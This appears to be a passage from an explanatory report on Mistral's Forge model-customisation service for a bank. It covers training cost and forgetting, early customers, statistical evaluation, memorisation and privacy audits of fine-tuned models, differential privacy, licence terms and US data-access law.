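The training method affects how much a model forgets. Biderman and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained Llama 2 models on programming and mathematics, with up to about 20 billion tokens of raw text. Training all the weights usually taught the models more of the new subject than LoRA did, but it also did more damage to their performance on unrelated tests. A bank that mainly wants its memos in the right format has little reason to accept that damage, though a bank that has to teach the model a new language may need to.

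Reinforcement learning seems to preserve more of a model's existing abilities than fine-tuning on examples does. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found this when they used both methods to train models to about the same level on a new task. They attribute the difference to the model learning from its own attempts in reinforcement learning, which keeps it close to the original model, whereas fine-tuning pulls it towards text that someone else wrote.

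The French company Racine.ai's work with a downloaded Mistral model shows one practical way to limit the loss. According to Hugging Face's *Mistral Military 24B*, the developers used LoRA to continue pre-training the 24-billion-weight model on about 4 billion tokens of military text, with eight H200 processors. They then merged the result with Mistral's own instruction-following version to restore its ability to hold a conversation. Their test has 561 open questions in French and English, and a program marks the answers by fixed rules. *Berthier Mistral Military 24B*, which appears to describe the same model, reports a gain of 6.7 percentage points over the base model.

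That is a modest gain, and it took at most a few days' use of one server. The comparison is with the base model, so it doesn't show whether the base model with a search index of the same military texts would have done better than the model trained on them. The texts are public, so anyone with the hardware could test this.

### How much computing power training needs

A common estimate for the arithmetic in training is:

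operations = 6 × active parameters × tokens

For each token, training takes about six operations per active weight, two to make the prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the weights. Large 4 has 49 billion active weights, so training it on 100 billion tokens, or about 400 gigabytes of plain text, takes 6 × 49 × 10^9 × 10^11 = 2.9 × 10^22 operations. A processor that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second needs about 20,000 hours for this. At the $30 an hour assumed earlier for eight processors, or $3.75 each, the run costs about $77,000.

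Memory is a bigger obstacle. For each weight, a standard training set-up stores the weight itself, its latest adjustment, a more precise copy and two running averages of past adjustments, which together take 16 bytes. It stores all of this even for the experts that a given token doesn't use. For Large 4 this comes to 17 terabytes, which would fill 88 processors with 192 gigabytes of memory each, before counting any intermediate results.

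| Model, all weights, 100 billion tokens | Processor-hours | Cost at $3.75 an hour | Memory | Fewest 192 GB processors | Time on that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large 4 | 20,400 | $77,000 | 17 TB | 88 | 10 days |
| Medium 3.5 | 53,300 | $200,000 | 2.0 TB | 11 | 7 months |
| Small 4 | 2,500 | $9,400 | 1.9 TB | 10 | 10 days |

Medium 3.5 costs more to train than Large 4, although it has an eighth of the weights, because it is a dense model. Small 4 costs an eighth as much to train as Large 4 and needs ten processors. The server on which the bank might run its models has only eight, so the bank would have to rent a second server or use LoRA. With LoRA, Small 4's frozen weights take up 238 gigabytes at 16 bits and fit on two processors, with room for the small set of added weights that LoRA trains.

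These estimates are low, because mixture-of-experts models rarely use their processors as efficiently as dense ones and a team will make several runs before it keeps one. Even so, adapting a model takes far less computing than training one from scratch. Franzen reported that Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 processors over roughly two months. That is more than 5 million processor-hours, over 250 times what the example needs.

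Fine-tuning takes little computing compared with the staff time needed to prepare the examples. If the bank has 2,000 examples of 16,000 tokens each, one pass through them with Small 4 takes less than one processor-hour by the same formula. If a loan officer needs 15 minutes to write or correct each memo, the examples take 500 hours of skilled work. The bank's estimate of what Forge costs should therefore include its credit department's time as well as Mistral's charges.

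### Training on petabytes

SiliconANGLE expected companies to feed Mistral's models petabytes of data, but even one petabyte of plain English text comes to 250 trillion tokens. A single pass through it with Large 4 would take about 51 million processor-hours, about nine times as many as Mistral used to train the model, and cost about $190 million at the same hourly price. The pass would take almost a year and a half on the 4,000 processors used for the original training.

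No bank will do that, and no bank has that much text. A million loan files of 20 pages each contain 15 billion tokens, or 60 gigabytes. Scans make up some of the rest of a petabyte, since one scanned page can take up a megabyte but contain only 3,000 characters. A petabyte of such scans holds about 750 billion tokens of text, one three-hundredth of what you would estimate from the file sizes. Much of that text will be standard clauses and duplicates.

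Much of the remaining data consists of payment tables, logs and sensor readings. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Mistral AI Reveals Frontier-Grade AI Models for Enterprise Workflows* lists structured data and operational records among the data Forge can train on. A language model can read a table of numbers as text, but this is an inefficient way to learn from it, and Mistral now builds separate models for the purpose. *Introducing Timestral* (2026) presents a family of forecasting models for sensor readings and similar series. The largest has 209 million weights, about one five-thousandth as many as Large 4, and runs on an ordinary server without a GPU. Customers can also fine-tune these models through Forge.

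Cloudera's Abhas Ricky would like customers to train models on their production runs, network telemetry and loan decisions. The first two look like work for a forecasting model. Loan decisions have a different problem, because a bank knows whether the borrowers it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether those it turned down would have. A model trained on past decisions learns to repeat them, along with any prejudice in them, and only partly learns who is a good risk.

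The hard part is therefore selection. For training a memo-writing model, a few thousand memos that the head of credit still considers good are probably more useful than the other 99.9% of the archive. Forge's data tools may help to find and clean them, but only someone who knows the bank can say which ones are good, and such people are scarce. In a survey that Patience cites, 42% of respondents spent more than half their time maintaining and organising data instead of using it.

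### What the first customers got

Mistral named six organisations when it launched Forge. FCC Singapore's *Mistral AI Launches Forge, a Sovereign AI Solution Born from Singapore Collaboration* lists them as the chip-equipment maker ASML, the telecoms company Ericsson, the European Space Agency, the consulting firm Reply and two Singapore agencies, DSO National Laboratories and the Home Team Science and Technology Agency (HTX). On its page about custom models, Mistral claims that more than 100 are in production, but it doesn't list them or define "custom", so the number may include small fine-tuned models as well as ones like HTX's.

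Ericsson's project is the example closest to a typical company's needs. Ericsson has a private programming language that no general model has been trained on, and Mistral adapted Codestral, its programming model, to translate old code into modern code. Salamanca said that migrating the code by hand would take a year, with each engineer needing six months to learn the system. She said the new process was faster and easier to scale, but gave no figure for how much faster, or for how much of the translated code worked. In its own statement, Ericsson calls itself a "design partner" and names code translation as one of the aims, which is better evidence that the project exists than that it has worked.

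The hedge fund in Salamanca's interview also had a private language for describing trading strategies. Mistral helped the fund write its own tests, then used reinforcement learning to make the model do better on them. The method suits this task because a program can check whether code runs and gives the right answer. But a model will usually improve on a test it is trained for. Salamanca gave no scores and the fund is anonymous, so outsiders have only her word that the model gave it a competitive edge.

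She also mentioned a public institution with damaged manuscripts, which is probably the Austrian Academy of Sciences. In March the Academy (2026) announced Apollo, a model for Ancient Greek that it is developing with Mistral and a company in the Reply group, using about 600 million words, or less than ten gigabytes of text. In *Apollo*, a talk on the project, Dolganov and Smith explained that they trained the model to restore missing text between surviving passages, and that their corpus is the largest collection of open-access Greek they know of. The best-documented example of a Forge customer's unusual data therefore seems to be based on public texts, which took years of scholarly work to assemble.

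Mistral (2026) advertises that Apollo makes more than a million unread papyri "accessible through AI" and cuts years of work to hours, but the same post lists deciphering handwriting as a future phase. Until then, someone has to transcribe an unread papyrus before Apollo can fill its gaps. Mistral gives no accuracy figure, although it could easily produce one by hiding words in intact texts and counting how many the model restores. The idea also did not need Forge, since a single researcher had already fine-tuned an open 8-billion-weight model from Meta for the same kind of restoration in *Instruct-Tuning Pretrained Causal Language Models for Ancient Greek Papyrology and Epigraphy* (Cullhed, 2024).

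HTX, which serves Singapore's police, prisons and border control, has published the most. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that HTX built by training Mistral Medium 3.1 on text in Malay, Indonesian, Tamil and Chinese, as well as Singapore's laws and policies. The model beat two open models of similar size, Nemotron 3 Super and gpt-oss, on tests of knowledge about Singapore. It also stayed competitive for its size on general tests, so the training doesn't seem to have weakened its general abilities much. But comparing it with other companies' models doesn't show how much the Singapore training improved on Medium 3.1. To judge that, a buyer would want to see Medium 3.1's scores on the same tests when it can search the same laws and policies.

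Mistral's *Mission‑focused AI* (2026) explains that HTX chose training because its systems are air-gapped and can't search the web, so the model needs the knowledge in its weights. Air-gapping alone doesn't make training necessary, because an organisation can build a search index of its own documents and keep it on the same air-gapped network. Knowledge in the weights is still useful for things that nobody would think to look up, such as local slang in a witness statement.

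DSO, Singapore's defence research organisation, went further and trained a mixture-of-experts model from scratch with Mistral. Mistral's *Building sovereign defense AI* reports "leading performance in its class" on tests of Southeast Asian languages, but doesn't give the scores or define the class. DSO's Hai Leong Chieu seems to have valued what his team learned at least as much as the model. He said that published research often lags behind what works in practice, and that working with Mistral gave his team access to that practical knowledge. It is sensible for an organisation with more than 1,800 engineers and scientists to pay for this, but a regional bank would get much less out of it.

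ASML is hardly an impartial customer, since it invested €1.3 billion in Mistral for a share of about 11%. It announced plans to explore AI in its products and research but did not report results from a custom model. The car maker Stellantis agreed to use a custom model across the company after a year of pilots, according to RCR Wireless' *Mistral targets industrial AI with Stellantis deal, ASML partnership*. Signing a bigger contract after a year of trials is decent evidence that Stellantis found something useful, but it doesn't show how much the training on its data contributed.

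The most specific numbers come from Crash Dynamics, a model Mistral introduced in December 2026 to predict how a car deforms in a frontal collision. Mistral trained it on 40,000 simulated crashes of eight vehicles, and its largest version has 1.5 billion weights. Adapting it to a more detailed simulation than any in its training data took one-eighteenth as much data as training a model from scratch. If this holds for a car maker's own vehicles, it is a strong case for adapting a specialised model, since one full simulation takes hours on hundreds or thousands of processor cores. Car makers are only beginning to try it on their own data. Mistral plans to release the weights in January 2027 and to offer fine-tuning through Forge after that.

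### Is a custom model worth having?

Mistral's Salamanca concedes that existing models "can get you very far", but says competitors can use them too, so a company needs something others lack to gain an advantage. She also rejects the idea that companies need only connect a strong general model to their systems through MCP, a common standard for linking models to tools and data. Some of her customers' problems, she said, are ones "no MCP server would ever solve". She thinks even agents need training to learn how the company works through a problem and which documents it uses.

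She also raised stability, saying that some companies had built products on closed models and their systems broke when a new release wrote longer answers. This is a good reason to hold the weights, but a bank that downloads Large 4 and never trains it has the same protection.

Patience, an analyst at the Futurum Group, thinks most companies don't need their own model, just one that is accurate enough and has reliable access to their information. He sees a real but narrow market for custom models in fields such as drug research, chip design, specialised legal work and classified defence projects. He thinks a general model with good instructions or light fine-tuning is enough for customer service, the most common use in his firm's survey. He doesn't consider retrieval a full solution either. He says its errors level off instead of disappearing, searches slow down answers, and upkeep grows with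 the number of documents.

He asked in March whether Mistral would publish, within two quarters, comparisons between models trained with Forge and rival models with retrieval. That period ended in September, and Mistral's accounts of HTX, DSO and Apollo contain no such comparison. This is a serious gap, because how the two compare is the first thing a buyer needs to know, and Mistral is best placed to measure it.

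General models have meanwhile improved at the kind of work Forge's first customers seemed to need it for. Smith (2026), in *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test*, reported in October that OpenAI's newest models had become much better at COBOL, Fortran and other languages with little public code. He warned that translating the code is only half the job, and that preserving the business rules and exact arithmetic is the harder half. *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* describes a similar experience at Mistral, whose engineers moved 40,000 lines of Fortran to C++ for an energy company. Their lessons are to check first that the old and new programs produce the same numbers, to document the code before moving it and to have people review the agents' work; they don't include training a custom model.

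Ericsson's language is harder for a model than Fortran because the public internet contains none of it. Even so, a company could try a cheaper method before paying for Forge. Large 4 accepts a million tokens, or about 1,300 pages, so the company could put the language's manual and several hundred worked translations into the request itself. At Mistral's API prices, sending that text costs $0.70 the first time and $0.07 for each repeat while it stays saved. If the model still writes bad code, the company has spent a few dollars to learn that it may need Forge, and it has a set of failures to train on.

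A custom model also goes out of date. HTX built Phoenix on Medium 3.1, and Mistral's current version is 3.5. To benefit from a better base model, an organisation has to repeat its training, check the result again and keep staff who can do both. Gartner's *Mistral Forge Matters, but Complete Control Over Models Comes at a Cost* (2026) warns of this burden on staff and governance. The training data, examples and scoring programs last longer, because the bank can use them on the next model, from Mistral or anyone else. It should therefore make sure that its contract lets it keep them in a form other software can read.

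Mistral's argument is strongest where the material is unlike anything on the public internet and a program can check the model's output, as with the hedge fund's language or simulated crashes. It is weakest for questions about documents that change, which are most of what a bank's loan officers ask. For the credit memos, the bank could test three options on 200 past cases: Small 4 with retrieval, Small 4 with retrieval and a cheap round of LoRA, and the strongest general model its rules allow. If the LoRA version isn't clearly better than retrieval alone, the bank would need another reason to start a larger training project.

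## Testing a customised model before it goes into use

Suppose the bank has used Forge to train Small 4 on its loan files so that loan officers can use the new model to check whether a borrower has broken a loan condition. The bank first has to test whether the training improved the answers. It also has to check whether the model's answers reveal what was in the files, because a trained model can leak that information even when access rules protect the documents themselves.

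Forge includes tools for testing a model on a customer's own measures, according to Mistral AI. The customer still has to choose the test cases and decide what result is good enough.

### Setting the pass mark

The model can miss a borrower's breach of contract, or it can raise a false alarm when there was none. If a missed breach costs the bank $5,000 on average and a false alarm costs $50 of an officer's time, a model with 15 missed breaches and 5 false alarms costs the bank $75,250. A model with 6 missed breaches and 30 false alarms makes nearly twice as many mistakes but costs $31,500.

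The bank should write down these costs and its pass marks before anyone sees a result, because people can easily find reasons to accept a model that took months to train. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026), a paper on software that assigns work to AI agents, suggests setting a minimum success rate, a maximum waiting time and a limit on the cost of each success. It also recommends splitting results by type of case. A model that improves on ordinary business loans but gets worse on ship mortgages could still have a better average because the bank has few ship mortgages.

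The test cases must be new to the model. A random split of the files doesn't guarantee this, since a letter in a test file may quote a memo in the training set. The bank should keep everything about one borrower on the same side of the split, and preferably use test cases dated after the last training record. It also has to keep test files out of the material it uses to generate synthetic examples. Two experienced officers can then agree on the right answer to each case before they see any model's answer.

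The bank should mainly compare its customised model with the original Small 4, giving both the same retrieved documents. Where its rules allow, it should also test a leading closed model on real or anonymised files. If the closed model is clearly better, the bank needs a reason other than performance to use its own.

### The same gain on 400 cases and on 100

In a hypothetical test of 400 cases, only the customised model is right on 40, and only the original model with retrieval is right on 24. The customised model therefore has 16 more correct answers, a gain of four percentage points.

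McNemar's test checks whether luck could easily explain such a gap. It uses only the 64 cases that one model got right and the other got wrong. As *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, the cases on which two models agree carry no information about a difference between them. If the models were equally good, each of the 64 would be like a coin toss, and the gap between heads and tails in 64 tosses has a standard deviation of √64, or 8. The result is

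z = (40 − 24) / √(40 + 24) = 16 / 8 = 2.0

This is just past the usual threshold of 1.96, which two equally good models would exceed about one time in 20.

| | 400 cases | 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Only the customised model is right | 40 | 10 |
| Only the original model is right | 24 | 6 |
| Both right or both wrong | 336 | 84 |
| Gain | 4 points | 4 points |
| McNemar's test | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Plausible range for the true gain (95%) | 0.1 to 7.9 points | −3.8 to 11.8 points |

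With 100 cases in the same proportions, the bank would have learned very little, because 16 coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 10 to 6 nearly half the time.

Even with 400 cases, the model passes only narrowly, and the result depends on the version of the test. Some software subtracts 1 from the gap, which gives 15/8 = 1.875 and a fail. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared five versions in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* and advised against this correction because it misses too many real differences. Yet *evalci* (2026), a program for comparing language models, applies it in its McNemar test when the models differ on more than about 25 cases. The bank should choose which version to use before it runs the test.

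If the true gain is four percentage points and the models differ this often, a test of 400 cases has only about an even chance of detecting the gain. With about 800 cases, the chance rises to four in five. The officers would have more answers to mark, but at 20,000 questions a day, a four-point gain would mean 800 more correct answers daily.

### Other skills, then real work

Since training can weaken skills the bank wasn't trying to change, the bank should also compare the two models on arithmetic, following instructions and indicating when the documents don't contain the answer. Finding no statistically significant loss doesn't rule out a real one. If each model correctly answers 12 of 400 general questions that the other gets wrong, the measured change is zero, but the true change could plausibly be a loss of 2.4 percentage points. The bank has to decide the largest loss it would accept,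 then test the models on enough questions to rule out a bigger one.

A model that passes can move on to shadow running, in which it answers real questions as they arrive but nobody acts on its answers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this for high-risk uses. Officers should reach their own conclusions before they see the model's, or the bank can't tell whether the model influenced them.

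Shadow running can reveal faults that earlier tests miss. In *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a case study of AI agents with physical bodies, it found 40% of the faults detected in new versions, and isolated tests had missed all of these. The share could be very different for a loan assistant, but loan officers will ask questions that nobody put in the test set.

The bank may have to wait a long time for the outcome. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that listed 100 people at risk of homelessness, while the existing process still decided who received rental assistance. Over the next year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services, and the model would have directed help to 17 people whom the existing process missed. A bank predicting defaults would have to wait at least as long. Checking whether a borrower has broken a condition is much quicker, so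 a few weeks of shadow running may be enough if they include a busy period such as the end of a quarter.

### Why access rules don't protect the weights

A properly configured search withholds the credit memo on the haulage firm from Paul, who sells the firm card terminals. But if the bank trained the model on all its credit memos, the model may have learned the firm's debt ratio of 3.4 from that memo. The weights don't record which memo a fact came from or who may see it. When Paul asks about the firm, the model could give him the ratio without running a search, so Ranger would have no document access to check.

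The model could reveal the memo's contents without repeating it word for word. Bhatt and colleagues warn that it may paraphrase what it learned, in ordinary use as well as in an attack. A filter on the answers can recognise an account number by its format, but it can't determine whether a remark about a firm's finances comes from a document Paul isn't cleared to read.

### How much fine-tuned models reveal

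Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, fine-tuned two small models with LoRA on emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. They mixed 2,000 emails containing phone numbers into 14,500 others, and repeated some of the 2,000 up to five times. They gave each model the text before a phone number and counted a success only if it completed the number exactly. The Llama model reproduced 33.5% of the numbers that appeared once in the training data and 73.6% of those that appeared five times. The Qwen model reproduced 44.8% and 94.4%, respectively.

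An attacker needs to know the preceding text, but a bank employee with the standard memo form already knows much of it. The Enron emails have been public for years, though, so the models may have memorised some of the numbers before fine-tuning.

In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System to diagnose diseases. Diagnosis improved, but the models also reproduced 3,192 items of protected health information. In 200 of the outputs, the researchers found 98 cases of other potentially sensitive details, such as diagnoses and family relationships. In separate experiments on continued pre-training, up to 87% of the memorised content remained after the models were fine-tuned for something else. An organisation therefore can't rely on later training to remove what a model has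 already memorised.

Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) got more mixed results in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They tried to extract names that appeared in the training documents but that the model never needed to write. On synthetic financial texts, they extracted 3,402 names before fine-tuning and 3,601 after it, so most of those names must have been easy to guess. On 26,306 German hospital discharge reports, they gave the model the text before each name plus the name's first letter, and the count rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 after it. The average over several training runs was about 46. A count of leaked facts therefore means little without the same count for the original model.

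All of these fine-tuned models are much smaller than Small 4, so the bank has to test its own model. Al Sahili and colleagues found that larger models reproduced more of their original training text, but Szep and colleagues found that fine-tuning did not consistently increase leakage in models with 8 to 12 billion weights.

### Testing for leaks

The cleanest test for memorised training data uses invented records, often called canaries. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, had a language model write 6,000 realistic but unusual emails. They added half to the training data and held back the rest. They then gave the trained model the first 50 tokens of each email and compared the next ten tokens it produced with those in the original. To account for correct guesses, they subtracted the model's successes on the held-back emails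 from its successes on the emails used in training.

To test whether the model memorises its training data, the bank could write 400 memos about invented firms, each with a random account number, and train the model on 200 of them. If the model then completes nine account numbers from those 200 memos and none from the other 200, it has memorised some of the data. If it completes nine from the first group and eight from the second, the numbers are too easy to guess and the test needs better ones. Some of the invented memos should appear once in the training data and others several times, as real memos do.

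Mitchell and colleagues also measured how much training raised the probability of each email:

score = log(probability after training) − log(probability before training)

If the memos used in training score consistently higher than the held-back ones, someone who can read the model's probabilities may be able to tell whether a particular memo was in the training set. At a bank, that fact alone can be confidential. If the model was trained only on memos about troubled loans, it would reveal which firms are in trouble.

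The bank should include the invented memos in the training run for the model it plans to use. Mitchell and colleagues replaced 6.4% of the training data in their main experiments, but a bank would want to replace far less, because large numbers of odd documents can make the model worse.

The bank should also try to extract real records. Staff with clearance can take a few hundred training memos, give the model the text before a sensitive figure in each, and count how often it reproduces the figure exactly. They should then run the same test on the original model. They should also ask plain questions, as Paul would. Retrieval has to be off during these tests, so that any fact in an answer comes from the weights.

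A model that passes these tests may still be vulnerable to a better attack. A pass also applies only to the version tested. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that further fine-tuning raised the recovery of private data from earlier training by 6 to 21 percentage points, so the bank has to repeat the tests each time it retrains the model.

### Reducing what the model can leak

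Removing duplicates is the easiest remedy. *Merlin* (2026) cites research in which removing exact repeats cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold, and other work where near-duplicates added about 0.8 times as much memorisation as exact copies. Ten lightly edited drafts of a memo could add about as much memorisation as eight exact copies, so the bank's software needs to find near-duplicates too.

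The bank can also replace names, addresses and account numbers with placeholders before training, but this doesn't make the files anonymous. A memo about "the town's only ferry operator" still identifies the borrower. Li, Qian and colleagues read outputs and found details that went beyond the standard definitions of protected information.

Access rules can still determine who may use a model. Under Bhatt and colleagues' rule, users must have access to every document in the model's training set, so training on more documents can reduce the number of people allowed to use it. Suppose all 300 credit staff may read 9,000 of the bank's 10,000 memos, but only 12 people may read the other 1,000. All 300 could use a model trained on the 9,000 memos, but only 12 could use one trained on all 10,000. Microsoft uses a method based on this principle in Copilot Tuning, its product for fine-tuning models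 on company data.

With LoRA, the bank can train a different addition to one shared copy of Small 4 for each group, and its software then loads the addition that matches the user's role. Training a single model to refuse requests according to the user's role is riskier. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) warns that such models may seem to enforce the boundaries between roles but fail on real data or detailed policies.

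Differential privacy is the only one of these remedies with a mathematical guarantee about individual training records. During training, the program limits how far any one example can change the weights and adds random noise. For any possible result of the training,

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the record) + δ

where δ is a very small allowance for failure. At ε = 0.1, including a record can raise the probability of a result by a factor of at most 1.11, apart from δ. At ε = 8 the factor is about 2,980, which is a very weak promise.

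In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) measured how well attacks could tell a model's training records from other records. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Against a model with a billion weights, their strongest attack averaged 0.98 to 1.00 without differential privacy, 0.73 to 0.78 at ε = 8 and 0.61 to 0.64 at ε = 0.1. They recommend strict settings (low ε), and found that LoRA generally gave the best balance between privacy and quality.

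The noise also makes the model worse at its job, sometimes much worse. Szep and colleagues measured the cost at ε = 6:

| Task | Documents | Score without differential privacy | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying financial texts | About 30,000 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Extracting details from pathology reports | 2,553 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Writing follow-up plans from discharge reports | 26,306 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

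Each task has its own measure, so the scores are comparable only within a row. The largest loss was on the smallest collection, which is a bad sign for a bank with a few thousand good memos. On the discharge reports, differential privacy cut the number of directly extracted names by about 40% with almost no loss of quality, but that benefit disappeared with a model of 8 billion weights. Preference training, which taught that model to prefer text with the names masked, cut the count from 48 names to 3 but lowered the task score from 0.74 to 0.70.

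Differential privacy usually protects one record at a time, but a borrower may appear in dozens of them. Bhatt and colleagues argue that protecting whole groups of related records would make the model perform too poorly to be usable. For most banks, it is probably better to remove duplicates and personal data, then limit who can use the model.

### After release

The bank can start by sending a small share of questions to the new model while the old one answers the rest. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) gives 10% as an example and recommends switching back to the old model automatically if quality falls. The bank should decide in advance how far quality can fall before the switch, as it did with the pass marks.

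After that, officers need to keep checking a random sample of answers, because users report only the mistakes they notice. If the model is normally wrong 5% of the time and officers check 100 answers a week, they will find eight or more mistakes in about one week in eight by chance. Twelve or more should happen by chance less than once in 200 weeks, so finding that many is a reason to investigate. The bank should also search the model's answers for the invented account numbers from the leak test. Those numbers aren't in anything the model can search, so if one turns up, the model has repeated its training data to a user.

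When quality falls, the bank can run the old and new models on the same recent cases. If the old model does better, the bank should go back to it, along with the instructions and search settings that worked with it. If both do badly even when given the right documents, the work has probably changed, perhaps because the bank introduced a new type of contract, and the model needs new examples and more training. If both do well when given the right documents, the problem is in the search.

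If the model leaks records it was trained on, the bank should withdraw it immediately, find out who received the information, and remove those records from the training data before training again. Going back to an earlier model is safe only if that model was never trained on the same records.

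## Checking who controls the model and the data

The bank's lawyers should examine Cloudera executive Abhas Ricky's September promise that customers will "own outright" what they build before loan officers rely on a customised model, because the bank can't easily do without it after that. Mistral AI likewise advertises models "you own and control". For that to be true, the bank needs a lasting legal right to use the model. It also needs to know which governments can demand its loan files, and how it would carry on if a supplier dropped out.

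### What the licences allow

Mistral releases its open-weight models under several licences. According to Mistral, Small 4 comes under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, alter, pass on or sell the model, whatever their revenue. A bank that only uses the model internally has no duties under the licence. If the bank passes the model on, it must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files it changed. Under the licence, the copyright permission is perpetual and irrevocable. A separate permission to use Mistral's patents ends for anyone who sues claiming that the model infringes a patent.

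Mistral released Large 4 under its own licence, adapted from the MIT licence. 日本時事新聞's *仏ミストラル、最大AI「Mistral Large 4」の重みを公開 1兆パラメーター、商用利用も可* (2026), a Japanese news article, describes its terms. Anyone may use, copy, alter and redistribute the model free of charge, and train new versions of it, but they must keep the copyright and licence notices. If they or an affiliated company run a "model as a service" business, they also need a separate agreement with Mistral before any commercial use.

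Such a business gives outsiders access to the model, for example through an API, and lets them control what goes into it. Running the model for the bank's own staff doesn't count, and neither does building it into one fixed feature of a product or passing requests to a model that someone else runs.

The mention of affiliates could affect a bank unexpectedly. Suppose its IT subsidiary sells hosted AI models to smaller banks. In an article on the release of Large 4, Cornelißen reads the licence as requiring such a group to get Mistral's agreement for every commercial use. The parent bank's loan assistant might then need Mistral's agreement too, although only the subsidiary sells access to models. A large banking group should ask Mistral about this in writing.

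Cornelißen also found the boundary unclear for products in which customers can type almost anything. A button that summarises a company's loan contract is probably a fixed feature, but an assistant that lets the company ask any question and upload any document is much closer to selling access to the model.

The rule affects hosting companies most, including the European ones that Cloudera works with. A bank that rents machines from STACKIT and runs Large 4 itself is an ordinary user, but STACKIT needs Mistral's agreement if it runs the model and sells access to it. Cloudera would also need Mistral's agreement if it operated the model for customers. The partnership presumably includes that agreement, but neither company has published the terms.

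Medium 3.5 may be the most restricted of the three. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026) quotes Mistral's statement that the model has a "Modified MIT license". Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) for its programming model Devstral 2 gives no rights to companies with revenue above $20 million a month. Almost any bank with 2,000 loan officers earns more than that. If Medium 3.5 has the same limit, the bank can't legally use the downloaded weights without a contract, even internally.

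| Model | Licence | Internal use by a large bank | Selling access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small 4 | Apache 2.0 | Free | Free |
| Large 4 | Mistral's own, based on MIT | Free, with a possible exception if the group sells model hosting | Needs Mistral's agreement |
| Medium 3.5 | "Modified MIT" | Probably needs Mistral's agreement | Probably needs Mistral's agreement |

The terms can also depend on where the bank gets the model. NVIDIA offers Small 4 under its Open Model License and mentions Apache 2.0 only as additional information. Versions of NVIDIA's licence have included a clause that ends a user's rights if the user disables a model's safety features without adding similar ones, and fine-tuning can weaken those features by accident. A bank that wants the Apache terms should download the weights from Mistral's page and keep a copy of the licence with them.

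Mistral's past licences are a poor guide to its next one. Mistral AI's 2025 page *Model weights* listed an earlier Mistral Large under a research licence. The French site Le Recul noted in October that Large 4's immediate predecessor had an Apache 2.0 licence, while Large 4's licence was still "coming soon". So the terms of Mistral's largest models became looser and then tighter again. Mistral can release Small 5 under any terms it likes, although it can't revoke the Apache licence for Small 4.

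### Can Mistral end the licence?

Neither 日本時事新聞 nor Cornelißen mentions a termination clause in Large 4's licence. The standard MIT licence has none, but the permission it grants isn't explicitly irrevocable. Lawyers generally assume that a company can't withdraw it from people who follow the conditions. French law might apply because Mistral is a French company. The French civil code prohibits perpetual commitments and lets either side end an open-ended contract with notice, but it's uncertain whether a court would apply this to a free licence for model weights. Trying to withdraw the licence would also greatly harm Mistral, since customers choose its models partly because nobody can take them away.

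A bank that is paying Mistral anyway can remove the doubt at little extra cost by asking for a contract clause that gives it an irrevocable right to use the weights it has received and any version it trains from them.

Ownership is harder to settle than permission, because courts may decide that copyright doesn't cover model weights at all. Copyright normally protects what a human author creates, and no person chose the trillion numbers in Large 4. In practice, the bank would control its trained version by keeping the file secret and with a contract that stops Mistral, Cloudera and their staff from using it elsewhere. Mistral can still give the original weights to anyone. If the bank used LoRA, the part it made is a small addition that doesn't work without those original weights.

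### What is left when a contract ends

| What ends | What the bank keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Its contract with Mistral | Open weights it has downloaded, and trained versions if it has the files and the right to use them | Forge, Mistral's engineers and any model it could use only under the contract |
| Its contract with Cloudera | The model files, and tables in the open Iceberg format | Support, updates and probably the right to run Cloudera's own software |
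| The deal between Cloudera and Mistral | Both of the above, if its own contracts continue | Joint support and future versions of the integration |

Losing Cloudera would be much worse for the bank than losing Mistral. The bank could load Small 4 into vLLM, the open-source serving program, and be answering questions again within days. Replacing the platform that holds its payment tables could take years. Other software can read Iceberg tables, and Apache Ranger, which holds the access rules, is open source, but the bank would still have to move every nightly job and retest every rule on the new system. The lineage records are a particular risk because they are in Octopai, which Cloudera owns, so the bank should check that it can export them.

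A bank that trains a model only on Mistral's own clusters may never receive the finished weights. It should get them after every training run, along with the training data, settings and test results, and check that the model runs without Forge.

### When a US court can demand the data

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, requires providers to disclose data within their "possession, custody, or control", wherever in the world it is stored. Congress passed it while the Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to hand over emails stored in Ireland, and the law settled that question. It applies to companies that provide communication services, or computer storage and processing, to the public. US authorities still need a legal order, usually a warrant from a judge if they want the contents of files.

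Possession and custody are fairly simple, because they depend on whether the company holds the data. Control is harder to define. Some US courts find that a company controls data only if it has a legal right to obtain the data, while others ask whether it could do so in practice. Under the second, broader test, a supplier with a working administrator login might be found to control the data, even if its contract forbids it to look at the files.

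Cloudera is a US company with US owners, so a US court can give it orders. What the court could make it hand over depends on how the bank uses Cloudera's software.

| Arrangement | What Cloudera holds | Could an order to Cloudera reach the loan files? |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the bank's machines, with no outside access | Contract and billing records | Very unlikely |
| The same, with remote support | Files sent to support, and perhaps a login | Yes for files it was sent; arguable for the rest |
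| Cloudera operates the service in a European data centre | The files, or the means to read them | Probably |
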